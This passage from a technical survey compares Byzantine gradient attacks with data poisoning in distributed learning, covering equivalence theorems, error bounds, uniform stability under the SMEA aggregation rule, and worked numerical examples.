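### Which gradients can data produce?

With timing equalised, the poisoner's remaining disadvantage is that its gradients must come from permitted data. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, while the convolutional network's gradient has 1.6 million, so single images can produce only a small subset of all possible gradient vectors. Averaging over several images enlarges this subset, but the poisoner still cannot produce every vector.

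Logistic regression has such a limit because the gradient of one example is the input multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. If an image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, its gradient cannot be longer than √3,072, or about 55, whereas a Byzantine worker could send a vector a million times longer. Deep networks have no such simple formula. The set of achievable gradients also changes with the parameters, and Bouaziz and colleagues could not tell in advance whether a given malicious gradient was in it.

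They could, however, vary the restrictions on the data. They ran the A Little Is Enough attack against SGD with plain averaging and compared three sets of permitted data: arbitrary numerical inputs, valid images, and valid images very close to a real one. The attack harmed the final model less as the restrictions tightened. Keeping the best model from any point in training, instead of the last one, also limited the damage.

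El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, restricted the poisoner further, to changing the labels of existing examples. The achievable gradients then form a nested series:

gradients from changed labels ⊆ gradients from valid images ⊆ gradients from any inputs ⊆ all vectors

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker still acts in every round and can read the gradients. It picks the label changes that turn the average gradient furthest from the honest direction. They proved that, for a linear classifier with plain averaging, no other choice within the budget does this better in a single step. Changing 5% of the labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. The attack did nearly as much damage as A Little Is Enough against the median and the trimmed mean.

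An attacker limited to a much smaller set of gradients therefore does not always do much less harm, because the set needs to contain only a few harmful vectors. But the proof covers only one step, and making the most damaging choice at each step may not produce the most damaging sequence. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used the one-step goal because optimising over the whole run was intractable.

### How much of the gap remains?

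Bouaziz and colleagues gave the poisoner both a new search method and more access, so comparing their attack with older poisoning cannot show how much each contributed. The metagradient attack shows that a better search alone can add more than 13 points. The gain from choosing new data at every step is harder to determine, because nobody knows the most damage that data prepared in advance could do.

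In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried gradient inversion without the repeated access. They put a copy of a network into a state meant to make many of its units stop responding, then searched for images whose gradients matched those computed in that state. They added 200 such images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 in MNIST, and trained a new network on the shuffled data. For most choices of digit, accuracy after five epochs was about 86–88%, compared with 96% on clean data.

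That is a large effect for 0.33% extra data. A network would lose about as much accuracy by misclassifying every image of one digit. But Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and some of the networks recovered within the five epochs, including one that had received 2,000 poisoned images covering all ten digits. The experiment does not show that the damage would last through longer training.

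With equal access, a gap of about 52 points also remained under Adam at 20% poison. Perhaps no valid images can produce gradients harmful enough to close it, or perhaps the search missed them. The gradient that does the most harm when an attacker can send any vector may not be the best target for an attacker limited to images, so even an exact match might not be the best attack. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that poisoning methods that do not start from a gradient attack may be stronger.

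More experiments of this kind could shrink the gap but could not prove that any of it is inherent. Boudou and colleagues instead derive a limit on generalisation error that holds for every data set a poisoner could fix in advance. They derive it from the constraints that the loss function places on the gradients of any data.

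## Why does some theory find the two threat models equally harmful?

Earlier theorems suggested that Byzantine failures and data poisoning are about equally harmful. Experiments conflict with this, which Boudou and colleagues call a paradox. Much of the theory comes from two papers led by Sadegh Farhadkhani, one from 2022 on learners without robust aggregation and one from 2024 on learners with it.

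### Turning a gradient attack into poisoned data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised federated learning. Each of N users trains a model θᵢ on their own data, and a shared global model ρ ties these local models together. Training minimises

Σ (loss of θᵢ on user i's data) + Σ λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²

where the penalty λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖² pulls the global model and each local model towards each other. In every round, the server sends out ρ, and each user updates θᵢ and reports the gradient of the penalty, 2λ(ρ − θᵢ). The server adds up these gradients and takes a step.

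The attacker controls one user and wants to move the global model to a chosen target. According to the theorem, if a gradient attack whose messages converge to a constant can do this, then a poisoned data set can bring the global model as close to the target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds. The proof uses an intermediate strategy, the model attack, in which the attacker freezes their local model at a chosen value and otherwise follows the procedure.

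Suppose λ = ½, so that each user reports ρ − θᵢ and training settles when ρ is the average of the local models. Nine honest users have so much data that their models stay at 1, and the attacker wants ρ = −10. At ρ = −10, each honest user reports −11, for a total of −99. A gradient attacker holds the global model there by sending 99.

A model attacker needs a local model θ that produces the same message, so −10 − θ = 99 and θ = −109. In general, θ = ρ − g/(2λ), where g is the message that the gradient attack converges to. Because the losses are convex, a point where all the gradients sum to zero is a minimum of the training loss, so ordinary training with θ frozen also converges there.

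The attacker now needs data that make the training procedure itself produce −109. If the model predicts y = θx, the attacker can submit many inputs x with the label −109x. This works under an assumption called local PAC\* learning: any user who supplies enough data consistent with some model gets that model back, whatever the other users supply. Personalised systems should have this property, since users with unusual preferences want a model that fits them, but it also lets an attacker fix a local model at any value. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression satisfy the assumption when each user's loss is a sum over examples, because a large enough data set then outweighs the penalty.

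The attack can need very little data. In linear regression, one poisoned example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N², so the example is easy to spot. Around N² examples with inputs of ordinary size also work. In an experiment on MNIST digits, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the global model to call every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2, and so on. The attacker needed 2,000 poisoned images, or 3.3% of the honest data. These images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an equally effective attack with valid values needed far more images.

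In experiments by Suya and colleagues, a similar share of poison did little harm to an ordinary linear classifier on digits. The personalised system is more fragile because the attacker's pull on the global model depends on how far the attacker's local model is from it, and the squared penalty puts no limit on this pull.

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the server adds up the gradients without a robust aggregation rule. With the squared penalty, a single attacker can put the global model anywhere under either threat model, so the two worst cases are equal because both are as bad as possible. A robust rule might still reveal a difference. Farhadkhani and colleagues also proved the equivalence for penalties that grow in proportion to distance, which limit each user's gradient to length λ. A gradient attack that took over the global model under the squared penalty failed under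 one of these proportional penalties. The equivalence therefore covers some learners with built-in protection, but not those that select which messages to use, as SMEA does.

The theory also covers only attacks that converge, and it compares the two threat models only by where training ends. Its poisoner may tailor the data to the honest users' exact data sets, whereas the poisoner studied by Boudou and colleagues knows only the distributions behind them. Deep neural networks generally violate the theory's assumptions because different parameters can compute the same function, but the theory essentially applies when only the last layer of a network is trained.

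### Two cases that no learner can tell apart

Farhadkhani and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, allowing learners to use any robust rule. Their bounds depend on two properties of the honest workers. The first, ζ (zeta), measures how much their gradients differ. Averaged over the honest workers, the squared distance between a worker's expected gradient and the honest average is at most ζ². The second, μ, measures how steep the loss is away from its minimum. The squared length of the gradient must be at least 2μ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest value.

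They proved that under data poisoning, no learner in a broad class can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

"Of the order of" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on f, n, ζ or μ.

The proof constructs two situations in which the server receives the same messages but different workers are honest. Suppose there are ten workers, two of them misbehaving, and the loss is ½(θ − x)², for which μ = 1. Eight workers hold only the number 0 and two hold only the number 4. Every worker computes its gradient correctly, so in each round the server receives θ eight times and θ − 4 twice.

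| | Poisoned workers | Honest workers' data | Best θ for honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | the two holding 4 | eight 0s | 0 |
| Case B | two of those holding 0 | six 0s and two 4s | 1 |

The learner must give the same answer in both cases. If it answers 0, its excess loss is 0 in case A and ½ · 1² = 0.5 in case B. If it answers 1, these losses are swapped. The best compromise is to answer 0.5, which gives an excess loss of ½ · 0.5² = 0.125 in either case. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the two expected losses still add up to at least 0.25.

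The honest gradients in case B have a variance of 3, so ζ² = 3 covers both cases. With other numbers of workers, the same construction gives a minimum excess loss of

(1/8) · f/(n − 2f) · ζ²/μ

which is 0.125 here and is always at least of the order of (f/n)(ζ²/μ). It grows without limit as f approaches n/2.

A poisoner needs very little skill for this. The poisoned workers hold ordinary-looking data and follow the procedure, and the poisoner doesn't need to know the aggregation rule. More data would not help the learner, because the two cases would be just as hard to tell apart if each worker held a million copies of its number.

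If a learner must also be exact whenever all the honest workers agree, it has to answer 0 in case A, and so ends up at a distance of 1 from the honest optimum in case B. That is a quarter of the distance between the honest workers' preferred answers, 0 and 4. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022, showing that no algorithm can guarantee a distance smaller than f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between honest users, even under data poisoning. Unlike the equivalence theorem in the same paper, this result also applies to robust algorithms.

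In both cases, new data from an honest worker would be identical to its training data. The generalisation error is therefore zero, and all the damage is optimisation error.

### Closing the gap from both sides

The 2024 paper also gives an upper bound of the same order for Byzantine failures, which follows mostly from the robustness criterion described earlier. Suppose training with exact gradients reaches a point where the aggregation rule's output is zero. The criterion then limits the squared length of the honest average gradient to κζ², whatever the Byzantine workers send. By the definition of μ, the excess loss is at most κζ²/(2μ). Good rules such as SMEA have a κ of order f/n, so the bound is again of order (f/n)(ζ²/μ).

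Every data poisoning attack is also a Byzantine attack, so for a learner with such a rule the results line up:

lower bound ≤ worst case under poisoning ≤ worst case under Byzantine failures ≤ upper bound

Farhadkhani and colleagues combined a damaging poisoning attack with a guarantee against Byzantine failures. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm from poisoning, and the guarantee gives an upper bound on the worst-case harm from Byzantine failures. Both bounds are of the order of (f/n)(ζ²/μ). Byzantine failures can do at least as much harm as poisoning, so both worst cases lie between these bounds and must be of the same order.

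The upper bound uses no property of the corrupted messages. Poisoners are more restricted, because their messages must be gradients of real data, but Boudou and colleagues point out that this restriction cannot improve the order of the bound on optimisation error, since poisoning can cause an error of that order.

For the match to hold, the number of workers n must be at least (2 + ν)f for some fixed ν > 0, which keeps the misbehaving share f/n below one half by a fixed margin. The ratio L/μ must also stay bounded, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move.

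Two errors of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. Suppose the honest workers hold six 0s and two 4s, as in case B, but the two poisoned workers hold −3.9. SMEA averages the eight gradients with the smallest variance. The honest eight have a variance of 3, while the six 0s and the two −3.9s have a variance of about 2.85, so SMEA discards both 4s. Training settles at −0.975, where the excess loss is about 1.95, almost sixteen times the 0.125 that no learner can avoid in the two-case example. Similarly, a Byzantine attack could do several times as much harm as the best poisoning attack without contradicting the theorem.

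### When every worker's data are partly poisoned

Real data sets may contain some bad examples on every machine as well as a few machines with nothing but bad data. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied a mixture in which the attacker can corrupt all the data of f workers, and up to b of the m examples on each of the others. The unavoidable error is then of the order of

(f/n)(ζ²/μ) + (b/m)(σ²/μ)

Here σ² bounds how much the gradients of individual examples differ within one worker's data. The second term reflects the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. If a worker holds eight 0s and two 4s and two of these examples are false, nobody can tell which two. Byzantine-robust methods also achieve this order, so they are optimal up to a constant against both forms of poisoning.

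The formula also shows that concentrating a given amount of poison in some workers is more harmful when workers differ more from one another than examples differ within a worker. For example, if μ = 1, ζ² = 3 and σ² = 1, corrupting all the data of 10% of the workers contributes 0.3, before constants, while corrupting 10% of every other worker's data contributes 0.1. However, this result applies to error on the workers' fixed data sets, not on new data.

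### Workers with identical distributions

When every honest worker's data come from the same distribution, the honest gradients differ only by chance, and those differences shrink as each worker gets more data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how fast the attacker's influence shrinks with them. For n workers with m examples each and strongly convex losses (convex, with at least some minimum curvature), they proved that distributed training with the trimmed mean finds parameters whose distance from the best ones is of the order of

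(f/n)/√m + 1/√(nm)

leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from nm examples. The first is the attackers' contribution, a share f/n of the typical chance variation in one worker's average. With 100 workers, 10,000 examples each and 10 misbehaving workers, both terms are 0.001. Four times as much data per worker would halve them.

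Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat this rate in general. Their lower bound comes from the problem of estimating an average, and it holds even if the misbehaving workers can only supply false data. If two possible values of the true average are about (f/n)/√m apart, most data sets that honest workers might draw are about equally likely under either value, and the misbehaving workers can hold data sets that hide the remaining difference. The learner again cannot tell the two cases apart, so the best achievable rate is the same under poisoning as under Byzantine failures.

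The rate depends on assumptions about the honest gradients. The trimmed-mean result requires extreme gradients to be very rare. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, assumed only that the variance in every direction is bounded. Their best methods achieve, up to a logarithmic factor,

√( (f/n)/m + d/(nm) )

where d is the number of parameters, and they proved a matching lower bound. The attackers' contribution is now √(f/n)/√m, which is ten times as large as before if 1% of the workers misbehave. Under this weaker assumption, honest workers can occasionally send extreme gradients, which makes it easier for attackers to hide. Zhu and colleagues also showed that the median and the trimmed mean can do worse than their methods by a factor of about √d, a serious loss for models with many parameters.

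Boudou and colleagues cite these results, along with a 2018 paper by Dan Alistarh, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Jerry Li, as evidence that error rates are comparable under the two threat models.

### Reusing a finite training set

The main bounds in the 2024 paper assume that each honest worker draws a fresh example from its own distribution at every step, so the model has no fixed training set to overfit. The analyses by Yin et al. and Zhu et al. let workers reuse the same data throughout training, but assume that all honest workers share one distribution. The bound for partly poisoned data allows both reuse and differences between workers, but does not cover error on new data.

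So none of these theorems covers the test error of a model trained by workers that hold different kinds of data and go through a finite data set repeatedly, which is the setting Boudou and colleagues study. Their separation between the two threat models does not contradict the earlier bounds, because it concerns how much the trained model can change when one honest example is replaced rather than how well training fits the honest data.

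## Is training less stable under Byzantine failures when both attackers are optimal?

Yes, training is less stable under Byzantine failures if the loss is convex, the server aggregates with SMEA and at least a third of the workers misbehave. Under those conditions, Boudou and colleagues found a Byzantine attack that makes training more sensitive to a single honest example than any data poisoning attack could.

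*Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), the first version of this work, gave a higher upper bound for Byzantine failures than for poisoning. This did not prove that Byzantine failures can do more harm, because the true Byzantine worst case might lie far below its bound. The preprint relied on a simulated attack as evidence that it does not. The 2026 version adds a proof that a Byzantine attacker can do the extra harm that the higher bound allows.

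### Uniform stability

An attacker who wants a large gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data has to make the model depend on accidents of the sample. Uniform stability measures this dependence. Take two honest data sets S and S′ that differ in one example, train a model on each under the same attack, and compare the losses of the two models at a test point z. A learner A is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of data sets,

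sup over z of E[ loss(A(S); z) − loss(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε

The expectation is over the random choices made in training. A larger ε means a less stable learner.

The attacker uses the same strategy in both runs. A Byzantine worker can still act differently in each, because it can react to the one example that changed, while a poisoner's data are fixed in advance and so are identical in both runs.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, in ordinary training, the expected generalisation error is at most ε. Boudou and colleagues extended the proof to training with misbehaving workers. Let z₁ be one honest training example and z₁′ a fresh example from the same worker's distribution. The proof compares the losses at z₁′ of two models, one trained on the original data and the other trained with z₁′ in place of z₁. The first model's loss is a loss on new data, and the second's is a training loss. The two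 training sets differ in only one example, so these losses differ by at most ε on average. Repeating the swap for every honest example and averaging the differences gives the generalisation error.

The inequality holds in only one direction. An unstable learner may still generalise well, so showing that lower stability leads to higher test error requires a separate argument.

The theorems also assume that the gradient of the loss has length at most some constant C, so moving the parameters by a distance d changes the loss by at most C × d. They assume the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L × d over the same distance. The step size γ must be at most 1/L.

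### The aggregation rule

In symbols, the robustness criterion described earlier, called (f, κ)-robustness, is that every group S of n − f vectors satisfies

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − average of S‖² ≤ κ · λ(S)

Here λ(S) is the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix, which is the group's largest variance in any direction. The inequality must hold for every group because the server does not know which group is honest.

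*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) introduced both this criterion and a rule that meets it, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The server computes λ(S) for every group of n − f vectors and outputs the average of the group with the smallest value. When each vector is a single number, λ(S) is the ordinary variance, so with three workers, one of them an attacker, SMEA averages the two numbers that are closest together.

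Allouah and colleagues proved that SMEA is robust with

κ = 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²

which is 0.56 for one misbehaving worker in ten and 8 for five in fifteen. The rule needs no knowledge of how the honest gradients vary, but it is expensive. With 15 workers, 5 of them misbehaving, the server has to check 3,003 groups. With 100 workers and 33 misbehaving, there are about 3 × 10²⁶. Boudou and colleagues chose SMEA because its optimisation error is of the best possible order, so their theorem concerns a rule that is hard to fault in theory but that nobody could run at scale.

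### The bounds for convex losses

In the table, T is the number of training steps, m is the number of examples per worker, and s is 1/((n − f)m). The upper bounds hold for every attack. Each lower bound is what some attack achieves against SMEA, up to a constant factor.

| | Data poisoning | Byzantine failures |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 2γC²T · [f/(n − f) + s] | 2γC²T · [√κ + s] |
| Lower bound, f ≥ n/3 | γC²T · [f/(n − f) + s] | γC²T · [√(f/(n − 2f)) + s] |
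| Lower bound, f < n/3 | γC²T · [f/(n − f) + s] | γC²T · f/(n − 2f) |

The term s comes from ordinary sampling. If the honest workers trained alone, their instability would be at most 2γC²T · s, which matches the bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for a single machine. More data per worker makes s smaller but doesn't change the attacker's term. Under poisoning, the attacker's term is f × m times as large as s, so with 10 poisoned workers and 1,000 examples per worker it is 10,000 times as large.

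The poisoning term f/(n − f) is always below 1 because more than half the workers are honest. The Byzantine term √(f/(n − 2f)) equals 1 when a third of the workers misbehave and grows without bound as f approaches n/2. With 49 misbehaving workers out of 99, the poisoning term is 0.98 and the Byzantine term is 7.

For every f from n/3 upwards, the Byzantine lower bound exceeds the poisoning upper bound, as long as the honest workers hold at least three examples between them. This follows from the explicit constants in the proofs, which show that the Byzantine attack achieves γC²T · [1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f)) + s]. Bounds "up to a constant factor" cannot show this when f is close to n/3, because the two terms are similar there.

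The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant for poisoning, but not quite for Byzantine failures, because SMEA's √κ grows faster than √(f/(n − 2f)) as f approaches n/2. The true Byzantine worst case could therefore be larger than the lower bound, which would only widen the difference between Byzantine failures and poisoning.

### Why poisoned runs stay close

Suppose two training runs start from the same point, one on S and the other on S′, and let δₜ be the distance between their models after t steps. In each round, SMEA selects n − f workers in each run and leaves out f, so at least n − 2f workers are selected in both runs.

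These shared workers can increase the distance between the two models only through the one changed example. Apart from that example, each worker sends a gradient of the same convex loss on the same data in both runs. Hardt and colleagues showed that, with a small enough step size, a gradient step on a convex loss never increases the distance between two models. For instance, with the loss θ²/2 and a step size of 0.5, models at 1 and 3 move to 0.5 and 1.5. The result also applies to poisoned workers, because false data still produce gradients of the real loss.

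The selections can differ by up to f workers on each side. No gradient is longer than C, so swapping f workers for f others adds at most 2γC · f/(n − f) to the distance. The changed example has a weight of 1/((n − f)m) in the average and adds at most 2γC times that. Together,

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + 2γC · [f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)]

Adding this up over T steps bounds the distance between the final models. Multiplying by C turns the distance into a difference in loss, which gives the upper bound in the table.

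The proof does not depend on how SMEA selects workers, so the same bound holds for any rule that averages n − f of the gradients, even if it selects them poorly.

### A poisoning attack that reaches the limit

Boudou and colleagues show that poisoning can cause this much instability using a simple loss, zθ, where θ is a single number and each example z lies between −C and C. The gradient is z, so a worker's gradient is the average of its data for any θ. Suppose C = 1, the step size is 1, and there are three workers with ten examples each, one of the workers being poisoned.

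Worker 1 holds only 0s, worker 2 only −1s, and worker 3 only 0.9s. Either worker 2 or worker 3 may be poisoned. The gradients are 0, −1 and 0.9. The closest pair is 0 and 0.9, so SMEA outputs their average, 0.45, and θ falls by 0.45 at every step.

If one of worker 1's 0s is replaced with −1, its gradient becomes −0.1, which is 0.9 away from worker 2's and 1.0 away from worker 3's. SMEA now averages worker 1's gradient with worker 2's instead of worker 3's and outputs −0.55, so θ rises by 0.55 in every step. After five steps, θ is 2.75, compared with −2.25 on the original data. At the test point z = 1, the two models' losses differ by 5.

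The upper bound for these numbers is 2 × 5 × (1/2 + 1/20) = 5.5, and a small change to the example reaches it. Suppose worker 2 holds only −1s, worker 3 holds only 1s, and worker 1 holds nine 0s and a single 1, which then changes to −1. Worker 1's gradient goes from 0.1 to −0.1, SMEA's output goes from 0.55 to −0.55, and the final models differ by 5.5. No poisoner could cause more instability in this learner, so the attack shortfall in instability is zero.

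With more workers, the construction has a neutral group of n − 2f honest workers and two other groups of f workers each, one honest and one poisoned. SMEA averages the neutral group with whichever of the other two gives the smaller variance. The two variances are so close that changing one example in the neutral group changes which group SMEA selects, which replaces f of the n − f selected workers at once.

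In the three-worker case, the choice is close enough for the changed example to alter it only if worker 3's gradient lies between 1 − 2/m and 1. That range is 0.8 to 1 with ten examples per worker, and 0.998 to 1 with a thousand. Uniform stability is a worst case over all data sets, so it includes such near-ties however rarely they would occur in real data.

The instability comes from selecting workers rather than from the false data alone. If the server used the plain average in the first version of the example, changing the one training example would shift the average by only 0.033 per step, and the models would end 0.17 apart. Boudou and colleagues note that plain averaging is as stable under poisoning as training without misbehaving workers. Its drawback is optimisation error, which can be unlimited when the poisoned data are arbitrary.

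In principle, a robust rule might avoid this cost. The gradients of a smooth convex loss have a property called co-coercivity. For any two parameter values u and v,

(gradient at u − gradient at v) · (u − v) ≥ (1/L) × ‖gradient at u − gradient at v‖²

When the gradient differs between two models, it differs in a direction that makes a gradient step bring them closer together. SMEA's output does not have this property, because the set of workers it selects can change abruptly. A robust rule that preserved this property would remove the swapping term from the poisoning bound. Boudou and colleagues know of no such rule and leave open whether one can exist.

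### What a Byzantine attacker can do instead

The argument used for poisoning does not hold for Byzantine workers. A Byzantine worker that SMEA selects in both runs may send unrelated vectors each time, so its contributions need not cancel. One that SMEA selects in only one run may send a vector longer than C.

Boudou and colleagues therefore bound Byzantine instability through the honest average. In each run, robustness keeps the server's output within √κ × C of the average of the honest gradients, since the variance of vectors no longer than C is at most C². The two honest averages behave as they would in ordinary training. In every round, the distance between the models then grows by at most

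2γC · [√κ + 1/((n − f)m)]

This holds for any (f, κ)-robust rule. *Fixing by Mixing*, an earlier paper by Allouah and co-authors, shows that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every such rule, so no choice of rule can bring this bound below the order of √(f/(n − 2f)).

The attack example again uses the loss zθ, with n = 3, f = 1, C = 1 and m = 10. One honest worker holds only 1s and the other only −1s, so the honest gradients are 1 and −1. The attacker sends 2. The closest pair is now 1 and 2, so SMEA outputs their average, 1.5, and θ falls by 1.5 per step. The attacker has excluded one honest worker from the average and made the output larger than any honest data could.

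If one of the 1s changes to 0, the first worker's gradient becomes 0.9. The attacker responds by sending a huge number instead. SMEA discards it and averages 0.9 and −1, which gives −0.05. The attacker has in effect withdrawn from this run but sabotaged the other, and this difference makes training unstable.

The table follows θ in the first poisoning example and in this one.

| Step | Poisoning, original data | Poisoning, one example changed | Byzantine, original data | Byzantine, one example changed |
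|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 | −1.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 1.10 | −3.0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −1.35 | 1.65 | −4.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −1.80 | 2.20 | −6.0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −2.25 | 2.75 | −7.5 | 0.25 |

The Byzantine attack leaves the models 7.75 apart, while no poisoning attack with the same numbers of workers, examples and steps can leave them more than 5.5 apart. The comparison uses this limit because the poisoning attack in the example, which leaves the models 5 apart, might not be the strongest possible.

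The Byzantine attack is still far from optimal. With honest gradients of 1 and −1, the attacker can send a number just below 3 and stay in the closest pair, which brings SMEA's output to almost 2. After the example changes, the attacker can still pair with −1 by sending a number just above −2.9, which brings the output to almost −1.95. The models then end nearly 19.75 apart.

The worst case under Byzantine failures cannot be much higher than 19.75. The general formula gives κ = 8 for three workers, but a direct calculation gives 4. Any other pair shares a worker with the closest pair and is at least as wide, so the averages of the two pairs differ by at most the width of the wider pair. The square of this width is four times the wider pair's variance. With κ = 4, the upper bound after five steps is 2 × 5 × (2 + 0.05) = 20.5. In this small example, the worst case is therefore exactly 5.5 under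 poisoning and between 19.75 and 20.5 under Byzantine failures.

### Where the square root comes from

With more workers, the honest workers split into two equal camps with gradients of C and −C, which makes their variance C². The f attackers all send the same number β, somewhat larger than C. They want SMEA to select all of them together with n − 2f workers from the camp at C, and to drop the camp at −C entirely. The variance of that group is

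f(n − 2f)/(n − f)² × (β − C)²

SMEA prefers the group as long as this is below C², the variance of the honest workers. When n − 2f is small, the group consists almost entirely of attackers who agree with one another, so its variance stays low even if β is large. Boudou and colleagues choose β so that the variance is C²/4, and SMEA's output becomes

C · [1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f))]

With 7 attackers out of 15 and C = 1, β is about 2.5. SMEA averages seven copies of β with one honest gradient of 1 and outputs about 2.3. Under poisoning, the output could not exceed 1 because none of the averaged gradients could exceed 1.

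The attack needs f ≥ n/3 because the attackers must be numerous enough to replace all the honest workers whose gradients share a sign. With fewer attackers, every group of n − f workers that SMEA could select contains honest gradients of both signs. Such a group already has a high variance, so the attackers have little room to shift the output. For example, with one attacker, five honest workers sending 1 and four sending −1, SMEA drops one of the workers sending −1 as long as the attacker sends a value below 1.5. The output is then at most 0.39, compared with an honest average of 0.11.

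When f is below n/3, the proved Byzantine instability is therefore only of order f/(n − 2f), which is at most twice the poisoning term f/(n − f). Boudou and colleagues conjecture that this is the true order for gradient descent with SMEA. If they are right, instability under the two threat models differs only by a constant factor when fewer than a third of the workers misbehave. The upper bound allows a larger gap, since √κ is of order √(f/n) when f is small compared with n, which is much larger than f/n.

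Boudou and colleagues also prove both lower bounds for stochastic training, where each worker computes its gradient from one randomly drawn example. The changed example may not be drawn for many rounds, so the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to m. The Byzantine attackers watch for the changed example and base their messages on everything they have seen so far. With the loss zθ, the two runs would receive the same gradients in every round that did not use the changed example, so the poisoning proof uses a loss that is quadratic near its minimum and linear further out. The first appearance of the changed example then moves the parameters, and from the new position SMEA keeps selecting the other rival group.

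### Strongly convex and non-convex losses

With a μ-strongly convex loss, whose curvature is at least μ in every direction, each gradient step brings two models closer together by a fixed percentage, so new differences compete with a steady pull and the number of steps drops out of the bounds. (The parameters must stay in a bounded region, because otherwise the gradients of such a loss would have no maximum length.) The upper bounds become

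poisoning: (2C²/μ) · [f/(n − 2f) + 1/((n − 2f)m)]

Byzantine: (2C²/μ) · [√κ + 1/((n − f)m)]

Under poisoning, only the workers that SMEA selects in both runs are sure to bring the two models closer together, and there may be as few as n − 2f of them. The attacker's term in the upper bound is therefore f/(n − 2f). The 2025 preprint gave the smaller term f/(n − f), but the 2026 version no longer claims this as an upper bound. The lower bound for poisoning is still of order (C²/μ) · f/(n − f), so the upper and lower bounds no longer match. With 49 poisoned workers out of 99, the attacker's term is 49 in the upper bound and 0.98 in the lower bound.

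The separation between Byzantine failures and poisoning is unproved for strongly convex losses, because there is no Byzantine lower bound to compare with the poisoning upper bound. SMEA's √κ is also only about twice f/(n − 2f) when f is close to n/2. The true worst cases under the two threat models could be far apart or nearly equal.

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Boudou and colleagues have upper bounds only. These apply to stochastic training with step sizes that shrink over time, in the manner of c/(Lt) at step t for some constant c. The Byzantine bound is larger than the poisoning bound by a factor of

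( [√κ + s] / [f/(n − f) + s] )^(1/(c + 1))

The pattern resembles the convex case, but as in the 2025 preprint, a difference between two upper bounds may reflect only the method of proof. Ordinary gradient descent has no useful stability bound here, because the changed example affects every step and a non-convex loss can magnify the resulting difference each time.

### Why the optimisation guarantees can still agree

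The earlier theorems show that poisoning and Byzantine failures cause optimisation error of the same order. That error depends on how closely the server's output matches the average honest gradient, whereas stability depends on how much the output changes when one example changes, regardless of its accuracy.

An attack can do great harm to training without making it less stable. Suppose the Byzantine worker in the three-worker example sends 2 in both runs. SMEA outputs 1.5 on the original data, although the honest average is 0, so the training direction is badly wrong. After the training example changes, SMEA averages 0.9 and 2 and outputs 1.45. The models end only 0.25 apart after five steps, the same distance as if the two honest workers had trained alone. The attack adds the same error to both runs, so the error cancels when one run is subtracted from the other.

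In the worst case, both kinds of attacker can distort the direction by similar amounts. With honest gradients of 1 and −1, a poisoner who sends 1 makes SMEA output 1, while a Byzantine worker can bring the output to just under 2. This difference does not appear in results that hold up to a constant factor. Proofs about optimisation track how much the honest workers' loss falls in each round. They rely on only two facts, which hold whatever the bad workers send: the honest workers' loss is smooth, and the robustness criterion limits the distance between the output and the honest average.

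Stability is much easier to prove when poisoned messages are known to be gradients of real data. Gradients of a smooth convex loss on fixed data mostly cancel when the two runs are compared, and those that do not cancel have norm at most C. A Byzantine attacker does not have to obey either restriction, though this does not settle which one matters more.

The two sets of results also disagree less than they first appear to, because they are sharpest for different numbers of attackers. The optimisation theorem guarantees matching errors only if the misbehaving share f/n stays below one half by a fixed margin. For any such margin, if at least a third of the workers misbehave, the proved lower bound on Byzantine instability is also only a constant factor above the poisoning bound. When 40% of the workers misbehave, for example, the attackers' term is 1.41 in the Byzantine bound and 0.67 in the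 poisoning bound. The terms differ by more than any constant factor only as f approaches n/2, where the optimisation theorem no longer guarantees a match. Nobody has yet shown that, at a fixed share of misbehaving workers, the threat models are of the same order for optimisation but of different orders for stability.

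## Does the difference in stability become a difference in test error?

The difference in stability only partly becomes a difference in test error. Boudou and colleagues proved that the stability gap becomes a gap in generalisation error for some data distributions, under the same conditions as for the stability gap itself. Their theorem does not cover the rest of the test error.

### Why instability is not enough

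Stability gives only an upper bound on generalisation error. For instance, if each honest worker's distribution always produces the same example, the generalisation error is zero however unstable the learner is.

A proof that Byzantine failures make models generalise worse therefore needs a distribution that often produces the data sets on which training is unstable.

### A distribution that exposes the instability

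Boudou and colleagues constructed such a distribution with the linear loss zθ and one example per worker. Every honest worker but one always holds the same number. The other one, which they call the pivot, holds 0 or −C with equal probability, so only two honest training sets are possible, and they differ in a single example.

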